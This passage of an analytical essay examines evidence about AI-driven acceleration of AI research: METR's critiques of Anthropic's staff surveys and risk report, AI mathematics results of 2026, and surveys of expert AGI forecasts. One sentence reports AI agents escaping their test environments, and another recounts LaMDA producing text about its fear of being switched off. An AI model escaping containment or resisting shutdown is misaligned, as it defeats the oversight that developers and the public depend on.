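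He also found Anthropic's interpretation of its own number strange. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. That would raise the uplift from 4x to 40x, which in Redwood's formula would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic may have meant that its staff's answers were mostly impressions and would have to reach 40x before the true effect was a doubling. If so, it was heavily discounting the survey it had just said it took seriously.

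The exponents in the formula are guesses. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, so making staff 4 times as fast could make AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. The extent to which experiments limit research matters as much here as how productive people feel.

Staff productivity is also hard to estimate from the amount of code people write. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from a report that Anthropic was producing eight times as much code that AI had plausibly more than doubled its researchers' productivity. If coding took half their time and every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the rest of the work has sped up too, or that researchers now write more code for each result. Other METR staff disagreed with Kwa, and a commenter described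 the second possibility. The commenter's team could test more product ideas than before, but a similar share of them turned out good.

### Using a staff survey as safety evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model's scores on most of the company's tests were too high to rule out dangerous abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

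METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, criticised this survey. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it even if they thought there was a 40% chance of automating an entry-level researcher's job, and a chance that high would not be reassuring. METR recommended letting people give any percentage.

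The way Anthropic ran the survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff in the first line that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model needed a stricter level of safeguards, and it headed the key table with a phrase about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents at first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the eleven who had given the answer it hoped for. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". METR had no evidence that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

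METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly for other reasons, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It also objected that Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

Self-reports don't always exaggerate what AI can do. In the 2025 trial, developers who liked their tools overestimated them, but the wording and follow-up in the Opus 4.6 survey pushed people towards underestimating the model. Anyone using a survey as evidence should check which answer would have suited the people who ran it.

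### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then examined the pace of AI progress itself by assessing Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

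Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out that limit when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

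The main public evidence is a score that Anthropic calculates by combining many benchmarks, using a method from the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1x, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9x. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

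With other companies' models included, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. But the newest unreleased models continued the faster trend, so a single jump is now a less likely explanation than when only public models were available.

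METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life".

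Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use computing power for research experiments. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power, and that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. Under Redwood's formula, research goes twice as fast if staff speed and experiment compute both double, but 1.46 times as fast if only staff speed doubles, so faster staff alone provide 46% of the extra speed. But if the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, one could fairly say that AI caused both increases. Part of the difference between the two estimates may therefore be about what counts as a cause.

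Outsiders can't settle this with the published evidence. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this finding themselves.

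METR has earned some of that trust. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also said that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. Even so, the public benchmark evidence alone would justify only a weak belief that progress has doubled. Most of the case for a figure as high as 2x depends on METR's judgement of data that nobody else outside the company can see.

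### Anthropic's own August estimate

In August 2026 Anthropic published its own estimate, that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR saw a private version of the same report that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but said it was plausible that the company did "exceed this factor of 2 overall".

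METR calculated from one of the private report's main indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference mattered because a doubled pace would meet the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its share filing in the first week of November. On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

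The public statement in August may have been literally true, but it suggested more distance from the threshold than the company's own numbers supported. Anthropic's employees had no similar reason to give a low number in a Slack poll about how much faster they were working. This may partly explain why outsiders could hear both "12 times" and "not yet 2" from the same company within about two months. The larger reason is that the employees were estimating how much faster they did their own tasks, while the company was estimating how much AI progress had sped up.

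### Level and trend

The two numbers may be compatible. If AI is responsible for 80% of a 1.9x acceleration, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Redwood's formula, staff would have to work nearly 4 times as fast to produce that speedup, so the October polls would be about three times too high.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, gets a much higher figure. She assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, and estimates that doubling AI progress would at first require staff to be 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she argues, so AI has to help more each month to keep up that pace. This brings her estimate for today to about 10x, close to the 12x in the polls. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Slightly different assumptions would remove the match, so it is only weak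 support for the polls.

People who corrected for exaggeration in 2026 may have overcorrected. In the spring, Redwood guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which implies that AI progress was about 1.2 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who devised Redwood's formula, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, both figures were too low, though AI's help may also have grown a lot since the spring. The 2025 trial was good evidence that people overestimate their uplift, but not that the uplift would stay small.

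The trend in self-reports can be right even when every individual answer is too high. If people always overestimate by the same factor, that factor cancels out when we compare years. METR's evidence fits this surprisingly well. In its 2026 survey, the median respondent put their uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, a rise of about 1.5 times. In the experiments, a group of developers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025, and the ten of them who returned for the later study took an estimated 18% less time with it. A job that took 100 minutes without AI therefore went from about 119 minutes with it to 82, which is also a rise in speed of about 1.5 times. The survey and the experiments point in the same direction, but the close agreement is partly luck, since they covered different people and slightly different periods. Both also have serious weaknesses, because the survey relied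 on memory and the second experiment used jobs that developers had selected.

Anthropic's surveys give a much less reliable trend. The answers rose from 1.5x in August 2025 to 12x in October 2026. Some of the increase surely came from better models, but the August survey was about productivity in general, while the October polls were about speed at one's own work. Also, as AI makes minor tasks quicker, people do more of them, and the gap between speed and value grows. The overestimate would then grow along with the uplift, making the trend too steep.

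Misjudging how fast uplift is growing also distorts a forecast more than misjudging its current level. Kokotajlo puts programmers' uplift at about 2x now and around 20x for an Automated Coder. If we assume for illustration that uplift doubles every year, it takes 3.3 years to get from 2x to 20x. If programmers overestimate today's level by a factor of 1.5, as they did in the 2025 trial, the true starting point is about 1.3x and the wait is 3.9 years, only seven months longer. If the level is right but uplift doubles every two years, the wait is 6.6 years.

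Forecasters therefore learn more from asking the same people the same carefully worded question every few months than from finding out exactly how fast those people are today. METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants and to run a similar one inside the major AI companies. It also recommends asking managers and productivity researchers, who may be better able than individual programmers to judge what the extra work is worth.

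## Being impressed by abilities that seem magical

Yudkowsky's third precondition is that an AI seems very smart to its builders in ways that still feel magical to them. Abilities they know how to engineer don't count. Builders are therefore hard to impress, because they know the most about how their AI works.

### How an explanation removes the magic

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in a 1966 paper that AI programs often dazzle even experienced observers, but that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops regarding the program as intelligent.

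People who build a program know from the start how it works, and they are often right to discount its success for that reason. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, knew that it relied on searching enormous numbers of chess positions, which was little use for anything else. But if human intelligence is also made of parts that are not intelligent in themselves, someone who fully understood an AGI could explain away every part of it and not realize they had built one.

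Neural networks weaken the discount because nobody designs their abilities part by part. Programmers write the training procedure, which sets billions of numbers that determine what the network does. A builder can know how a model was trained and still not know how it does a sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the size of the answer, another works out that it must end in 5, and the model combines the two. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

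The sceptic's objection that a model "only predicts the next word" can't explain away its success at a task, because it is equally true of models that fail. But the word "magical" now excludes very little, because nobody can fully explain how a large network does anything, including what it does badly. Whether someone meets Yudkowsky's precondition therefore depends almost entirely on how impressed they are, and people have been very impressed by programs with very limited abilities.

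### ELIZA and LaMDA

Weizenbaum's paper described his program ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and rearranged the sentence around them. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, it repeated her sentence with the pronouns swapped. If it found no keyword, it could reply with a stock phrase such as "please go on". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world.

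In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on his chatbot ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists also took such programs seriously. In 1966, Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer might treat several hundred patients an hour.

ELIZA is better seen as evidence that a short conversation is a poor test of intelligence than as a false alarm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, because its builder was never impressed by it. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to tell humans from machines in five-minute text conversations. People took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time. They took GPT-4o, a far more capable model, for the human 21% of the time when it had no instructions to play a character.

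Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, tested whether the company's conversational model LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory text. In his conversations with it, the model produced text about its rights, its feelings and its fear of being switched off. In June 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that he believed it was sentient. He said that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics.

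Lemoine's published transcript shows how leading his questions were. He told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. It agreed. When the *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said it didn't. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the robot she wanted. But if LaMDA's answers depend on what the questioner seems to want, they aren't evidence either way about whether it is sentient. The writer Janelle Shane made the same point by interviewing GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, about its life as a squirrel, which it readily described.

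Google rejected the claim and dismissed Lemoine in July. One of the executives who examined it was Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who now says AGI arrived with the first large language models. He had just written in *The Economist* that he felt the ground shift under his feet when he talked to LaMDA. He and Lemoine were both impressed by the system but drew different conclusions. Whether LaMDA was sentient is a separate question from whether it was AGI, and nobody has a test that could settle whether it was sentient. LaMDA was clearly not AGI by any demanding definition. In February 2023, Google's own advertisement for Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, misidentified the telescope that first photographed a planet outside the solar system.

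### What changed experts' minds in 2023

The third precondition is about leading researchers. In 2023, several of them said publicly that AI had shaken their beliefs. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He soon estimated 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

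Geoffrey Hinton was impressed that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long considered a sign of real understanding. But his main argument was that the method for training neural networks might be better than whatever the brain uses to learn. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. Copies of a model can also share what each has learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking.

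The comparison favours the networks less once their training data is counted. GPT-3 trained on hundreds of billions of words, whereas a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. So networks may store knowledge better than people do but need more examples to learn it. Hinton replied to this sort of objection that a trained model can learn a new task very quickly. He estimates that smarter-than-human AI will arrive between 2028 and 2043, so nobody can check his forecast yet.

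Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book on minds and self-reference, changed his mind more suddenly. In June 2022 he published some nonsensical questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. The model answered with a world record for walking across the English Channel and a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt. Hofstadter concluded that it was unaware of its own ignorance. About a year later, he said in a podcast interview that GPT-4's abilities had made some of his core beliefs collapse, which he called "a very traumatic experience", and that he now feared AI would soon eclipse people.

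Hofstadter had believed that thinking requires loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself. He said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. If GPT-4 really was thinking deeply, he was right to doubt his theory, because a single counterexample can refute it. But the theory's failure wouldn't show when AGI will arrive. He also remained critical of the models' writing. That summer, a reader sent him an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice, and he called it a travesty in *The Atlantic*.

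The most detailed account is Microsoft's *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues described several months with an early version of GPT-4. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes. It did all three, and they concluded that it could reasonably count as an early and still incomplete AGI. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research, described almost exactly the same feeling as Yudkowsky. He told *The New York Times* that his scepticism had turned into frustration and perhaps even fear, and that one wondered "Where the heck is this coming from?"

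The paper also reported that GPT-4 often got sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 wrong unless it wrote out the steps, couldn't plan a text whose beginning depended on its end, and had no lasting memory. The authors admitted that their approach was partly subjective. Critics objected that outsiders couldn't repeat the tests, because OpenAI had not released the version tested or disclosed its training data. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said that big companies were using the format of a research paper for public relations.

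Later models improved most on weaknesses that can be fixed by reasoning for longer. Models that reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, can do such sums easily. Memory improved much less; for example, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. Bubeck's team was right that GPT-4 was unusually general and incomplete, but the word "sparks" did not indicate how much was missing.

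### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians could judge AI by more than their impressions in 2026, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of how anyone feels about it. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AI had not yet produced a single world-beating result. Five weeks later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

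Suppose you place *n* points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count grows hardly faster than *n*, so that no fixed power of *n* above 1 can be achieved. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the model built sets of points with about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10⁻³⁸. The extra factor, *n*^ε, reaches 2 only when *n* has about 3 × 10³⁷ digits, but any fixed ε above 0 refutes the conjecture. A human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

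The model surprisingly used advanced number theory to solve a geometry problem, drawing on what Quanta Magazine (2026) describes as a distant branch of mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the solution the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). OpenAI chose which mathematicians saw the result early and published their reactions, but those mathematicians could read the proof.

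In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable to refute the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a map defined by polynomials can be undone in a small region around every point, it can be undone everywhere at once. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions that sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be undone everywhere at once.

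Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote about the counterexample the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026). He points out that anyone can check it with a short calculation, but that at first it looks like "a massive miracle". About 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, far more than there are numbers to adjust in three polynomials of that degree, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

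Other people had already explained much of what seemed miraculous, and Tao gave a simpler explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, so you can split it back into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes with the linear factor. Three different inputs therefore give the same output. But if you change the inputs only slightly, the roots barely move, and you can still tell which one belongs to the linear factor. So the map from factors to cubic can be undone locally but not globally. The last step is to cut this example down to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao still has no completely satisfying geometric explanation for why that works.

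This is Weizenbaum's effect again, except that Tao's explanation shows only why the counterexample works. How Claude found it is what bears on intelligence, and the explanation doesn't cover that. A programmer who said "I could have written that" about ELIZA was right, but the mathematicians who now understand the counterexample had not found it in decades.

In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems, including one about quantum games that Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) admits that he hadn't heard of the Jacobian conjecture before its refutation, but says the August results affected him personally. How impressed experts are therefore depends partly on whether AI has reached their own field yet. When many experts become convinced that AGI is imminent, this can reflect the order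 in which AI reaches different fields as much as any jump in its ability.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns large systems of simple equations in which some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. It states that even finding values that satisfy 1% is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a whole class of famously hard problems is easy. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reported her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She thought the paper read as if someone on psychedelics had written it. At its centre she found a code, a way of encoding a solution so that one can test it by reading a small part. She called it "some alien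 craziness", as it was completely new and neither of the codes she would have expected.

Moshkovitz then studied the proof with Subhash Khot (who had posed the conjecture), several other experts and GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that by the end of October she could describe the innovation in five words, "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool that had failed in earlier attempts. She could now explain where those attempts got stuck and how the new code gets round the obstacle. It took her about three weeks to turn the alien part into a technique she could teach, but nobody in the field had found it before.

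Other proofs relied on older ideas. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that both proofs seem to end with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. He called this "the oldest trick in the book", though the steps before it were far from obvious.

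### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. In his letter, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he had the idea of combining two methods from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He was most amazed when Claude suggested how to imitate, with whole numbers, a step in an older proof that seemed to have no equivalent there. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what Claude can do when an excellent mathematician chooses the direction, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

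He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. But people still didn't understand it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician quoted by McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Some of what made the proof seem superhuman was padding. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge claimed a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the Lean code long for fun. The true figure was about 60,000 pages. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less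 than 0.5% of the original length. A reader stunned by an incomprehensible proof can't easily tell whether its ideas are deep or nobody has tidied it up.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a real proof must give people insight, which would disqualify this one for now. Their view of what mathematics is for is reasonable, but it doesn't make the achievement less impressive as a sign of ability, since the theorem is true and nobody had proved it in 167 years.

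### What the specialists inferred

Specialists who agreed about the proofs drew different conclusions about AI in general. In September 2025, Aaronson thought AI could help an expert who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. He went much further, concluding that the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". He reasoned that if he had been shown the past few weeks' news in 2006, he would have agreed that it looked like the Singularity's beginning. That news included AI agents escaping from their test environments, so he wasn't relying on mathematics alone.

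Tao has been more reserved. In December 2025 he wrote that he doubted current tools were close to true general intelligence, but that a weaker "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. He compared it to a magic trick, where awe fades or turns into technical respect once you learn how the trick works. He might put this differently after September 2026, when he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, declared that language models could now solve major open problems in many fields. But their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), was about mathematics and the behaviour of AI companies, and they didn't claim that the models had become generally intelligent.

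Moshkovitz imagined a future in which people with vision supply ideas and AI checks and carries them out. Yudkowsky drew the most alarming conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that can be tested definitively, and that this unfortunately includes making better AI. This is plausible for well-specified research tasks, but nobody can test a choice of research direction as quickly as Lean checks a proof.

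### Separating the impression from the test

An open problem is a better test than most examinations because its answer can't already be in the training data. Tests in 2023 did run into this difficulty. Horace He, a software engineer, found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Bubeck's team avoided the difficulty in part of its work by using programming problems published after the model's training, and GPT-4 still did about as well as human users of the site the problems came from.

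It matters just as much whether an impressive result can be checked. Terence Tao used to complain that AI proofs looked perfect but hid mistakes too stupid for any human to make, according to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, rejects such a proof however good it looks, but physics has no equivalent. In late November, a physicist working with GPT-6 Astra posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity, and a post promoting it drew over a million views. Physicists still disagree about whether the theory is right, so for now any judgement of AI's ability based on it rests on an impression.

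However, even a correct proof doesn't show how often the AI fails. If OpenAI's models tried 400 problems to get their 372 results, they succeeded 93% of the time, but if they tried 40,000, they succeeded less than 1% of the time. Both would be astonishing, but only the first would make the models reliable. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's release left out a well-known conjecture of his, since he assumed the company had tried it. About a month later, a start-up using an unreleased Claude model announced a proof of it. Tests in which mathematicians pick the problems avoid the bias of reporting only successes. One such test, First Proof, has now had two rounds.

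One can also look for failures that a person with the same ability wouldn't have. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave GPT models letter-analogy puzzles of the kind Hofstadter made famous, but with the alphabet in a shuffled order. People still did well, but the models did much worse than with the normal alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles if allowed to write and run code to count the letters. The models may therefore have failed at counting rather than at analogy.

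About two days after the Jacobian counterexample, John D. Cook, a mathematician who works as a consultant, asked Claude whether most people had expected the conjecture to be true. Cook (2026) recounts in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that Claude told him nobody had found a counterexample and asked for his source. The model's training had ended before the discovery, but a human who had just made it would know about it. Bubeck's team noted the same gap in memory in GPT-4.

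### Whether being this impressed means AGI has arrived

Yudkowsky claimed that an AI which impresses its own makers to this degree would more or less be an AGI already. This would be right if AI abilities came bundled as human ones do. Someone who can prove the Riemann hypothesis can almost certainly book a flight, learn a colleague's name and notice when a plan has gone wrong. We are so used to this that when we see one very impressive ability, we assume the rest are there too. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that AI has overtaken people in arguably the most difficult human mental endeavour. Even if it has, AI may learn what people find most difficult before it learns some of what they find easy.

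Astra's uneven scores confirm that an AI can have some of the abilities in the bundle without the others. It gets a nearly perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest problems but less than half marks on AutomationBench. Aaronson similarly noted that he still unloads his own dishwasher, though that chore doesn't count against AGI if the term refers only to intellectual work.

Hinton, Hofstadter and Bubeck's team were impressed in 2023 by AI that seemed smart in conversation. This weakens a possible defence of Yudkowsky, that he meant this kind of AI and not one that merely proves theorems. A reader of his essay later noted that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was an AGI or the impression was wrong. The experts mostly accepted neither conclusion. Bubeck's team called GPT-4 incomplete, and Hinton still expected AGI to take at least five more years.

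Yudkowsky's own reaction to the Riemann proof also allows for a gap between astonishing abilities and AGI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that may soon produce something deadly. He was talking about danger, not about how to define AGI, so he hasn't strictly withdrawn his claim. Still, in 2017 he expected this kind of astonishment to come with AGI itself.

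The length of the gap between experts being impressed and AGI arriving depends on whose idea of AGI you accept. If Agüera y Arcas is right, there was no gap, because AGI had already arrived when the experts were impressed in 2023. If Brockman is right, the gap was about three and a half years. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI has not yet arrived, so the gap is already longer than that and still growing.

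## How expert forecasts of AI have scored

Whatever their reasons for thinking AGI is near or far, experts usually state their view as a date or a probability, and a dated forecast can be checked once the date has passed. Forecasts of AGI itself are hard to score because people disagree about whether it has arrived. But many experts have also forecast test scores, revenue and mathematical proofs, and the dates for some of those forecasts have now passed.

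### Two wordings, seventy years apart

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They ask mainly about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, which had 352 respondents. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within about 45 years. A random subset instead answered a question about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave that a 50% chance within about 122 years.

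Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be close together. Yudkowsky thought the gap between respondents' dates showed that they had no real model of AI progress. In his view, people give such answers "when you ask people to produce an estimate they can't estimate" and they have a sense of which answer sounds respectable.

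Commenters on his essay suggested a less damning explanation, that a wish to be consistent could have pushed the second group's answers later step by step. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, this group had given dates for four individual ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then for one of their own choice that they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just put that occupation 80 years away can hardly put all occupations 45 years away.

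*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap in 2023 and lists other possible causes. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Grace's team doesn't know which cause matters most. These other possible causes weaken Yudkowsky's explanation more than his conclusion, because people with a settled view of when AI will surpass them would not move the date by seventy years after a few questions about surgeons and truck drivers.

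Another choice of wording made a large difference. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half got fixed periods (usually 10, 20 and 50 years) and supplied the probabilities. In 2023, the first half put even odds on high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second half within 34. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, giving the two halves equal weight, which produced the widely quoted date of 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

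| Survey | Respondents | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (1,714 dated tasks, 774 occupations) | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2022 sample size comes from the journal version of the same paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues.

### The thirteen-year shift

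The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, gave a date of 2060. It also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. GPT-2 came out between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and it doesn't seem to have made researchers think human-level AI was any closer.

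Then the date moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace's team also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. This suggests that researchers did not reach the new date mainly by noticing that particular abilities were arriving sooner.

Distant dates can shift by more years than near ones. But the forecast for high-level machine intelligence also moved further in proportion to the wait than the forecasts for most of the tasks one would expect to lead to it. It fell from 38 years away to 24, a cut of over a third, while most of the specific tasks were less than ten years away, so that a shift of even one year was a tenth of the wait or more. This looks like the effect of respondents being impressed by AI as a whole, as Hinton and Hofstadter were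 that year.

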